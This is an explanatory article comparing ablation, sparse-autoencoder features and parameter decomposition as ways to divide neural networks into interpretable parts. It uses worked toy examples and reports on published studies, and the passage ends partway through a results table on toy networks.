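# Decomposing neural networks into components: do ablation, features and parameters pick out the same parts?

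## Three ways to divide a neural network into parts

A neural network is a function with a very large number of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation those numbers carry out. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this work to reverse engineering an engine, where you break the object into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it. How to divide a network into parts is still unsettled. The parts defined by the architecture (neurons, attention heads, layers) often don't each do a single, intelligible job.

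Researchers have tried three ways to divide a neural network into parts. One is to remove or alter pieces of the network and observe the output (ablation and intervention). Another is to search the network's internal activity for recurring directions, called features. The third is to split the weights into a sum of smaller pieces, called parameter components. People describe the results of all three in much the same words, such as "this part detects surnames", so it is easy to assume that the methods find the same parts.

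### Inside a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and then adds to that vector layer by layer. Write hᵢ for the vector at one token position after layer i. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the update as a running sum:

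hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here aᵢ is the output of the layer's attention block and mᵢ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The running sum is called the residual stream. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so blocks pass information to one another only through the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

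An attention block consists of several heads, which move information between token positions. Each head uses a query and a key matrix to settle how much weight an earlier position gets, and a value and an output matrix to settle what the head copies from there. The MLP works on one position at a time. Leaving out small correction terms, its output is

m = W_out φ(W_in x)

where x is the block's input and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of φ(W_in x) are the activations of the neurons. A neuron thus owns one row of W_in, which fixes what it responds to, and one column of W_out, which fixes what it adds to the stream. For a sense of scale, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small language model with four layers, a stream of 768 dimensions, and six heads and 3,072 neurons per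 layer. Its blocks hold 24 weight matrices, six to a layer.

### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's parts, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Sharkey and colleagues note that polysemanticity also occurs in attention heads.

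The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. If each property of the input is rare, a network can use a separate, slightly overlapping direction for each one and so represent far more properties than it has dimensions. Those directions need not line up with the neurons, so a single neuron contributes to many of them.

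One network in "Toy Models of Superposition" had to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so when one property is fully on, each neighbour falsely reads cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and each of the two far directions reads cos 144° ≈ −0.81. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a slightly negative offset can remove the 0.31 as well. The properties need to be rare because when two on either side of a third are on together, the false reading on the third doubles to 0.62, which is much harder to distinguish from a real one.

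Superposition and polysemanticity are different phenomena. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. One could rotate all the stream's coordinates, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically, so no axis of the stream is special. The axes of the MLP activations are special, because φ acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis.

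Neurons are still worth considering as parts. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons could almost completely account for how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. That is about as compact as the best accounts built from learned features. Neurons had looked worse partly because earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after W_out has mixed the neurons together, and those required circuits some 100 times larger.

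### Dividing by ablation and intervention

Ablation removes some or all of a part's contribution and measures how the output changes. It tests parts that researchers have already chosen, such as a head, a neuron or a direction. The measured change depends on what replaces the removed contribution.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the options on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, Mary hands over an apple, and the sentence stops before the recipient's name. The model correctly predicts "John". A(x) denotes the value of a part A on the input x.

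| Ablation | What replaces A(x) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of the damage here (median part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | the average of A over many inputs | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | the value of A on another input drawn at random | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | 0.907 | 100% |
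| Counterfactual | the value of A on a matched input with the names changed | 1 | 88.9% |

Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes the information that part A carried about x. Spoofing inserts something false, so that later layers treat x as a different input or receive a combination of signals that never arose in training. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything A carried about x, so any damage beyond that of the optimal constant must be spoofing. For the median head or MLP block, nearly nine tenths of the importance measured by zero ablation therefore comes from the replacement value, not the missing information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) offers a reason why zero ablation does so much damage. All components share one residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one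 can push the inputs to later components outside their usual range.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation on one input with its value from another input. A researcher runs the model on the Mary and John sentence and again with other names, copies one head's output from the second run into the first, and checks whether the prediction changes. If it does, that head's output carries information about the names that the rest of the network uses. Counterfactual ablation is the same operation, although some authors use "activation patching" for any replacement. Patching between matched inputs causes less spoofing because it leaves most of the sentence in place. But it tests only the difference between the two inputs, and many behaviours have no good matched input.

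Researchers can also use ablation to evaluate a whole set of parts, called a circuit. Arora and colleagues keep the circuit, set each part outside it to that part's mean value, and compute faithfulness, the share of the original behaviour that remains (ideally 1). Then they ablate the circuit instead and compute completeness, the share that remains without it (ideally 0). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such evidence establishes the effect of one kind of intervention on the prompts tested, but not that the circuit is the only one that can produce the behaviour. More than one set of parts can pass these tests.

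### Dividing by features

The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a representation, meaningful or not. Sharkey and colleagues prefer to call the things a dictionary learns "latents", to avoid confusion. From here on, "feature" means a direction in activation space found by a sparse dictionary, whether or not the network uses that direction.

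The most common dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features. In the form that Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use, with E for the encoder matrix and D for the decoder:

z = σ(Eh + b)  and  ĥ = Dz + b′

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The encoder computes an activation zₖ for every feature k, and σ keeps these activations non-negative and mostly zero. The decoder then adds up the columns of D, which are the feature directions, each scaled by its feature's activation. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes too much activation, commonly through the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) instead uses TopK, which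 keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations and drops the penalty. The L0 is the number of features active at one token position. Gerasimov and colleagues' main dictionary has 16,384 features for one layer of GPT-2 and an L0 of 64. Researchers choose the dictionary size, and larger dictionaries tend to break a broad feature ("cats") into narrower ones ("Siamese cats", "Persian cats"), which is called feature splitting.

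An SAE describes what is in the stream at some point, and is silent on how it got there. A transcoder takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

z = ReLU(Ex + b)  and  TC(x) = Dz + b′

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but a different training target. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes the SAE as reconstructing a representation and the transcoder as approximating a computation. One advantage of transcoders is that the direct effect of a feature on a feature in a later transcoder is the product of the earlier feature's activation, which varies with the input, and the dot product of its decoder column with the later feature's encoder row, which is the same for every input. Transcoder features also seem about as interpretable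 as SAE features. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

Both dictionaries are trained as separate models, and they copy the network imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary with 16 million features for GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Their deeper objection is that the network's mechanisms are in its weights, and the activations are what those mechanisms act on.

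### Dividing by weights

Early attempts on the weights, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reviews, either read individual parameters directly or applied singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factoring a matrix. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = Σ u vᵀ

On an input x, one such component contributes (v·x)u, so it adds the direction u to the output in proportion to how much of the direction v is present in x. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) therefore treats a component as a mechanism that reads one direction and writes another. SVD also produces components of this form, but it yields no more of them than the rank of the matrix, makes them all at right angles to each other, and ignores how the rest of the network uses them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) allows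 more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which the network needs if it computes in superposition.

Any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, so extra conditions are needed to choose among them. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four: the pieces sum to the original weights, any combination of the pieces inactive on an input can be removed without changing the output, each piece is as simple as possible, and each input activates as few pieces as possible.

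The condition on removal defines what it means for a piece to be unneeded. Every component gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. In the 2025 formulation, one replaces W by

W′ = Σ m u vᵀ,  where m = g + (1 − g)s

and s is any number from 0 to 1, chosen separately for each component. The network's output must stay approximately the same for every choice of the s values. A component with g = 1 has to stay whole. One with g = 0.4 may shrink to 40% of its size and no further, and one with g = 0 may stay, shrink or vanish. Nobody can try all the combinations, so the training procedures sample them or search for the most damaging ones, while an auxiliary network learns to predict g.

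This requirement is stricter than switching off all the unneeded components at once. If one component raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the logit, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important. The requirement is also stricter than removing components one at a time. If two components are duplicates and the network needs only one, each can be removed on its own, but they cannot both have an importance of zero.

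A component can be called active because it is causally important. Bushnaq and colleagues also use a second meaning, the size of v·x scaled by the length of u, which measures how strongly the component responds, whether or not the response affects the output. Later layers can cancel the effect of a strong response. An SAE feature is active when its z is above zero, which is closer to the second meaning. An L0 of 50 therefore counts different things in a dictionary and in a weight decomposition.

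### Four senses of "the same part"

Two parts can point in the same direction, be active on the same inputs, have the same effect when removed, or recur when someone runs the method again. Parts that match in one of these ways often don't match in another, even when they come from two runs of a single method.

Researchers usually compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Many studies count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is 0.7 or above. Every part described so far except the attention head has an input direction and an output direction. These are a neuron's row and column, a feature's encoder row and decoder column, and a component's v and u. Anyone comparing parts across methods has to specify which direction they are using, and the two vectors have to belong to the same space.

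Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, works out how direction and activity combine. Li trained SAEs on image encoders several times from different random seeds and paired each feature in one with its closest counterpart in another. On a given token the first feature adds the vector zd and its partner adds z′d′, with d and d′ of length one. Square the difference between these, sum over all tokens, divide by the summed square of the first, and the result is

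error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ the cosine between the two records of activation across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is small only if all three are close to 1. Whatever r is, the error cannot fall below 1 − c²ρ². At the customary threshold of c = 0.7 that floor is 0.51 even for two features with perfectly matched activity, so a "match" in the usual sense may leave half of the contribution unaccounted for.

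Li then removed each feature and, separately, its partner, and compared the changes in the encoder's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. As a check, Li copied a dictionary and shuffled which encoder row went with which direction. All 640 pairs then had a cosine of exactly 1, but none passed. In a rarer, opposite kind of failure, one pair agreed well at the layer itself (error 0.178) but failed at the output (0.451), so the later layers had magnified a small difference.

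Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to which features influence each other across layers. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-160M, a small open language model, for cases where a feature already in the residual stream and a feature written by the MLP together predict a feature in the next layer. Removing the MLP's feature had a strong effect in 38,125 cases. In 88% of these, neither earlier feature reached a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the feature it helped to produce. The figure was 54% in a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B. The study tested whether features influence each other, rather than whether they are identical.

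Testing for recurrence requires one of the other measures to decide whether two parts match, and the result depends on the measure. For one type of SAE on an image model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average agreement between seeds of 0.69 by direction, 0.65 by which images activate the feature, and 0.28 by correlation of the activations. All three figures come from the same dictionaries and the same pairing of features.

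Published estimates of how many features recur across training runs vary widely when features are matched by direction alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so their results need not conflict. In the GPT-2 study, many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing features from that smaller group barely hurt the model's predictions. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned was largely the same.

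An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the same features as another SAE. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched the reference's under a strict criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

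Parameter components also come from a training run with a random start, so the same question applies to them. It doesn't apply to neurons and heads, because the architecture fixes them. But repeating an ablation study can give a different result for the same neuron or head if the prompts or the replacement value change.

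## A two-neuron layer divided by neurons, features and weights

The three ways of dividing a network can disagree even when the network is small enough to work out by hand. The example below is an illustration, not an experiment. Two inputs, a and b, each have a strength of 0 or 1. A hidden layer of two neurons computes

h₁ = a + b  and  h₂ = a − b

and the two outputs are (h₁ + h₂)/2 and (h₁ − h₂)/2. These work out to a and b, so the network just copies its input, but each neuron on the way mixes the two. The layer has no ReLU. That keeps the arithmetic simple, but it also means that the neuron axes are not privileged, as they would be in a real MLP.

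| Input | Hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | Output | Output without h₁ | Output without h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| b alone | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| both | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

### Removing neurons

When only a is active, setting h₁ to zero changes the output from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), so h₁ contributes to both outputs. Setting h₂ to zero on the same input causes an equally large error. Zero ablation does not isolate a neuron for either a or b.

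Activation patching ranks the neurons differently. Suppose a researcher copies a neuron's value from a run where only b is on into a run where only a is on. Neuron h₁ is 1 in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, but patching h₂ changes the output from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both rankings are right, because h₁ counts how many inputs are on and the two runs have the same count. If every run had exactly one input on, h₁ would always be 1, and replacing it with its mean would do no damage.

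### Three features for two inputs

A sparse autoencoder could describe the hidden layer with three features:

- a: activation ReLU(h₂), direction (1, 1)
- b: activation ReLU(−h₂), direction (1, −1)
- "both": activation ReLU(h₁ − 1), direction (2, 0)

Each input in the table activates exactly one of these features, at strength 1, and the reconstruction is perfect. A dictionary with features only for a and b could also reconstruct the layer perfectly, but it would need two active features whenever a and b are both on. SAE training rewards sparsity, so it favours the dictionary with three features.

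The feature "both" points along the axis of neuron h₁, so the two have a cosine similarity of 1, but the neuron is active on all three kinds of input and the feature on only one. The feature also passes a causal test, since removing it when both inputs are on changes the output from (1, 1) to (0, 0). Even so, nothing in the network is dedicated to the combination. The output weights recover a and b separately, in the same way whether or not the inputs occur together. A transcoder would not avoid this problem, because it can build the same three features from the inputs, as ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b − 1).

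### Why "both" cannot be a parameter component

Let W be the matrix that turns (a, b) into (h₁, h₂), and suppose W splits into pieces, one of which, P, is needed only when both inputs are on. Then removing P while keeping every other piece must leave the output unchanged when only a is on. Removing P changes the hidden layer by P's first column in that case, and because the output weights are invertible, any change in the hidden layer changes the output. The first column must therefore be zero. The same argument with only b on shows that the second column is zero, so P is the zero matrix and W has no component for "both". The output weights can't contain one either, because it would have to map the hidden vectors for a alone and b alone, (1, 1) and (1, −1), to zero, and these vectors span the hidden space.

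*Interpretability in Parameter Space* makes a similar argument about a layer that applies a linear map to language data. A transcoder could keep adding narrower features to describe the map, but a parameter decomposition should settle on a single component, because extra ones would stop the pieces from summing to the original weights. The two-neuron network shows that the sum alone is not enough. Take three pieces that write the following to the hidden layer:

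- P_a writes (a − b)·(1, 1)
- P_b writes (b − a)·(1, −1)
- P_both writes (a + b, b − a)

The three pieces add up to (a + b, a − b), as required. Each kind of input also gives the right output when only its own piece is kept. But when only a is present, P_b contributes (−1, 1) and P_both contributes (1, −1). These contributions cancel, so removing only P_both changes the output to (1, −1). The pieces fail because parameter decomposition requires unneeded pieces to be removable in any combination, not just all together.

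In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues use that stricter rule to exclude invented components. They imagine a mechanism that needs two components, and a decomposition that replaces them with many narrow ones, each fitted to one activation from the training data. The output is right if only the matching component is switched on. When the procedure also switches on some of the supposedly unneeded components, the output is too large and points in the wrong direction.

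### Which weight division is sparser depends on the data

W can be divided by input, into one piece that reads a and writes (1, 1) and another that reads b and writes (1, −1). It can also be divided by neuron, into one piece that reads a + b and writes to h₁ and another that reads a − b and writes to h₂. Both divisions satisfy the rules, because the pieces sum to W and each piece is unneeded exactly when it contributes nothing. Parameter decomposition favors whichever division needs fewer pieces on average.

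Suppose both inputs are on in a fraction q of cases, and the rest are split equally between a alone and b alone. Division by input needs one piece when one input is on and two when both are, for an average of (1 − q) + 2q = 1 + q. Division by neuron needs two pieces when one input is on but only one when both are, because a − b is then zero. Its average is 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q. Division by input is sparser when q is below 1/2, and division by neuron is sparser when q is above 1/2.

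Another candidate is a mixed division, in which one piece reads a and writes (2, 0) and the other reads a − b and writes (−1, 1).

| Division | Pieces on a alone | Pieces on b alone | Pieces on both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By input | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + q |
| By neuron | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 − q |
| Mixed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 − q/2 |

The mixed division is sparser than the other two whenever q is between 1/3 and 1. A piece is idle only on inputs at right angles to the direction it reads, and in two dimensions each piece can be idle on at most one of the three kinds of input. The sparsest pair therefore has one piece idle on each of the two most common kinds, and "both" becomes one of those kinds when q passes 1/3.

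The weights stayed the same, so parameter components depend on the data as well as on the network. The published definitions include this dependence. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* specifies using as few components as possible on the network's training distribution, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, specifies using as few as possible on each datapoint in the training dataset. Decomposing one network on two collections of text could therefore give two different sets of parts, each valid for its own collection.

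The piece that reads a − b responds with +1 to a alone and −1 to b alone, so it has two functions, distinguished by sign. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in practice in some decompositions, where a component seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activation pointed along its reading direction or against it. They add an extra training penalty on components that are needed often, to encourage such components to split, but are not confident that this is the best choice.

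### Features of the activations or features of the model

The feature "both" illustrates a general objection to decomposing one layer's activations in isolation. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that do this are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations explain the statistical structure of the vectors at that layer, while features of the model are the ones its own computations use. One way to make the difference precise is to define the first as the features that give the shortest description of the activations, and the second as those that give the simplest causal graph of the whole network.

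Data can have structure that a network doesn't use. For example, a network might take two numbers, x and y, and process them separately, although every pair in the data lies on one complicated curve. The activations will contain the curve, and a dictionary will describe it, but none of the network's computations depend on it.

A network can also create structure that it never uses. Suppose ten neurons each compute ReLU(wx + c) of a number x, with their own w and c, and the next layer adds them up to approximate x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional hidden space matters to the next layer, and it can be identified only from the output weights. In a large layer, thousands of such circuits could overlap. A dictionary might then return many directions that are active on sensible-looking groups of inputs, although no later layer uses them.

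The case closest to "both" involves coloured shapes. If later layers use colour and shape separately, the model's features are blue, red, square and circle. A dictionary with four features will instead learn blue square, red square, blue circle and red circle, because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. With two sets of nine properties and three from each set present at once, separate features need 6 active out of 18, while features for pairs need 9 active out of 81, so a well-trained SAE would find the separate ones. But the network might still be using the pairs. Activations from a single layer can't show which it uses, because a network doesn't necessarily use the sparsest description.

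Some readers replied to the essay that researchers can already test whether the network uses a feature by changing it and watching the output. This test is good at ruling out a feature the network ignores altogether, but weaker at ruling out one that merely overlaps with something the network uses, and the feature "both" would pass it.

Other readers thought that finding the right concepts in the wrong groupings was a smaller problem than the essay's title suggested. They argued that it is useful to know that a network represents "red" and "square", even if it stores them in some other arrangement, and that a computation can be worth studying at several levels of description. If one feature stands for red squares and another for red circles, adding their effects recovers the effect of red. The essay's defenders answered that the same argument would justify using neurons. Neurons describe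 the activations without error, and every feature of the model is some combination of neurons, but the purpose of a decomposition is to find which combinations the network uses. The critics replied that SAE features, unlike neurons, are at least meant to be understandable to people.

I find the defenders' answer decisive for one purpose only.

A readable regrouping may be enough to learn which concepts are present in a layer, but it can mislead someone trying to reconstruct how the network computes something.

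Another reply was that an explanation of a network has to include data anyway. Someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B can't tell whether it is safe without finding out what A and B are. Apollo's researchers did not consider their own argument conclusive, which is why they put "may be" in the title. Their proposed remedies include using information from several layers at once and decomposing the weights directly.

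### Animals and attributes

A layer may not have one correct set of features for a dictionary to find or miss, though the discussion so far assumes it does. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, spanned by 50 directions that stand for attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is then a mixture of these attributes. Some circuits use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others use the furriness direction to work out whether someone with an allergy will have trouble, or the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies.

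Both sets of directions are features of the model, since circuits read both, but they don't fit into one dictionary. The animal features, each multiplied by its strength, already add up to the full activation, and so do the attribute features, so adding both sets together gives twice the activation. Halving every strength corrects the sum, but a circuit that reads only "elephant" then appears to get half its input from the elephant feature and the other half from 50 attributes. If the dictionary contains only animals, the allergy circuit has up to 1,000 small connections, and if it contains only attributes, the elephant circuit has 50.

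Critics of the example argued that if an elephant is just a sum of attributes, then the attributes are the real units and the model has no separate notion of an elephant. Defenders answered that some sums are special because circuits read them directly, and that leaving them out of a description makes those circuits look needlessly complicated. It is an open question how common this is in real language models. If it is common, no single dictionary for a layer can be right, and it would be better to separate the circuits first and then see which directions each reads and writes.

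### The strong feature hypothesis

Many features seem to correspond to directions in activation space, and changing activations along them often changes a model's behaviour as expected. The strong feature hypothesis goes further, holding that everything a network computes consists of operations on such directions, and that people can understand the meaning of each direction on its own. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network, and someone could check a model for safety by going through the list.

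One objection is that the world may not divide into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and a large enough dictionary could give every datapoint its own feature, which would explain nothing. Another objection is that some useful quantities have meaning only within the computation. For example, a variable that counts passes through a loop is easy to understand if you know the program, but hard to identify from the program's inputs and outputs.

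The deeper objection is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. A chess program may choose one move over another because a long search found slightly better continuations. It must represent its choice somewhere, but it may not store the reason anywhere. Likewise, a model could pursue a goal through many small habits, with no direction that represents the goal. Features can still help us find particular things inside a model, but the objection undermines any guarantee that rests on having listed them all, because the list would omit a goal of that kind.

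### Features that break down into other features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the related hope that a big enough SAE finds a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

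To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the feature mostly duplicated information already there. On GPT-2, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 of these relative to the one with 768. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29 when that feature was active and 2.70 otherwise. So small dictionaries leave some information out, rather than only describing it more coarsely.

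Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for rugby broke down into sports, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. To check that the breakdowns were informative, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the pieces and asked it to pick the original feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

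This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, but the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The test also doesn't show whether the network uses a feature as a whole or in pieces. In the two-neuron layer, the direction for "both" is exactly the sum of the directions for a and b, and splitting it gives the right answer. In the animal example, "elephant" would split just as neatly into attributes, although some circuits use it as a whole. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* suggests that the Einstein feature points partly towards physics because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to activations in that direction. Confirming this would require examining the weights.

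Leask and colleagues don't claim that canonical units are impossible. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task.

### What the evidence leaves undecided

Dictionaries sometimes disagree for a simple technical reason. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that when one direction dominates a layer's activations, each SAE run rebuilds it from a different set of features. They also found that handling this direction separately makes the most important features much more consistent. But better training can't remove every ambiguity, because the two-feature and three-feature dictionaries for the two-neuron layer are both perfect.

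The problem extends beyond features. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tried two ways of explaining a network. One finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets it. The other starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the activations for a place where the network might carry it out. Neither gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm matched different subspaces. The hidden layer in the worked example also has at least two interpretations, since we can say that it stores a and b or that it stores their count and their difference, and either account predicts every output.

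Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude that features are underdetermined as mechanisms because the evidence that supports one set would support others equally well. They advise researchers to treat the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis to test. A researcher who finds a selective neuron can check whether the rest of the layer can still do the computation without it, and one who finds a pattern across a whole layer can check whether a few neurons are enough to produce it.

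Ablation alone doesn't establish a part's role, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing attention head, and the measured effect then includes their response. Hu and colleagues therefore ask for predictions specific enough to distinguish rival accounts, such as which later quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay the same. They also allow that several levels of description may each capture a different part of the mechanism.

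## Toy networks whose mechanisms are known

Researchers can check a decomposition directly if they already know which mechanisms a network contains. The first two ablation-based methods for dividing weights were Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, January 2025) and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, June 2025). Their developers tested both on small networks chosen for this purpose. In the simplest networks, the correct decomposition follows from the arithmetic, but in the network most important to the argument, it proved less certain than the developers had assumed.

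### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

APD, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and looks for components P₁, P₂, … of the same length. One component can therefore include weights from several layers, and its matrices can have any rank. Training minimizes three losses together.

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.

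The minimality loss rewards using few components on each input. APD does not test removals directly but estimates each component's importance from gradients. The gradient of an output fₒ gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and its dot product with P estimates how much fₒ would change without that component. The attribution of P is the root mean square of these estimates over all d outputs:

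A(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x) · P)² ]

APD keeps the components with the largest attributions, runs the network with only those, and penalizes any difference from the original output. The researcher sets k, the average number of components to keep per input.

The simplicity loss discourages high rank. Gradient descent can't minimize rank directly, so APD penalizes Σ λᵖ, where p is below 1 and the λs are the singular values of an active component's matrices (the strengths of the rank-one pieces that SVD would give).

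The minimality and simplicity losses come from the idea that a good decomposition gives a short description of what the network does on each input. With C components, naming an active one takes log₂C bits, and each unit of its rank adds α bits. Two rank-one pieces that are always active together need 2log₂C + 2α bits as separate components but log₂C + 2α as one, so they should merge. If they are usually active on different inputs, merging adds α unnecessary bits whenever only one is needed. At α = 0 everything merges back into the original network, and at very large α every component has rank one.

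### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues kept the faithfulness loss in SPD and replaced the other two. SPD splits each matrix into rank-one pieces from the start, so it needs no simplicity loss. (They call these pieces subcomponents, and reserve "component" for a group that works together.) It also learns to predict importance instead of estimating it from gradients. Each piece has its own tiny network, which takes the piece's response v·x and outputs a causal importance g. At every training step, SPD draws a random r between 0 and 1 for each piece, multiplies the piece by

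m = g + (1 − g)r

and penalizes any change in the network's output. A second version of this loss masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others intact, which makes training less noisy. Random masks can miss a rare, damaging combination, so the later language-model study by Bushnaq and colleagues adds a deliberate search for bad ones.

The remaining loss is the sum of gᵖ over all pieces. Without it, SPD could set every g to 1 and reproduce the network perfectly. This penalty also discourages needless splitting. If SPD splits a needed piece in two, the penalty for that piece doubles, because both halves are still needed and have g near 1. In an SAE, by contrast, replacing one active feature with two copies at half strength halves a penalty on squared activations.

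### Five inputs in two dimensions

The simplest test is the pentagon network of Elhage and colleagues, which computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each of the five columns of W is the hidden direction for one input, and the network uses a column only when its input is on. The known mechanisms are therefore five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. SVD cannot find all five because W has rank two.

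APD and SPD both found them in this network and in a larger one with 40 inputs and 10 hidden dimensions. The length ratio in the table compares the length of a component's column with that of the true column.

| Network | APD: cosine similarity | APD: length ratio | SPD: cosine similarity | SPD: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
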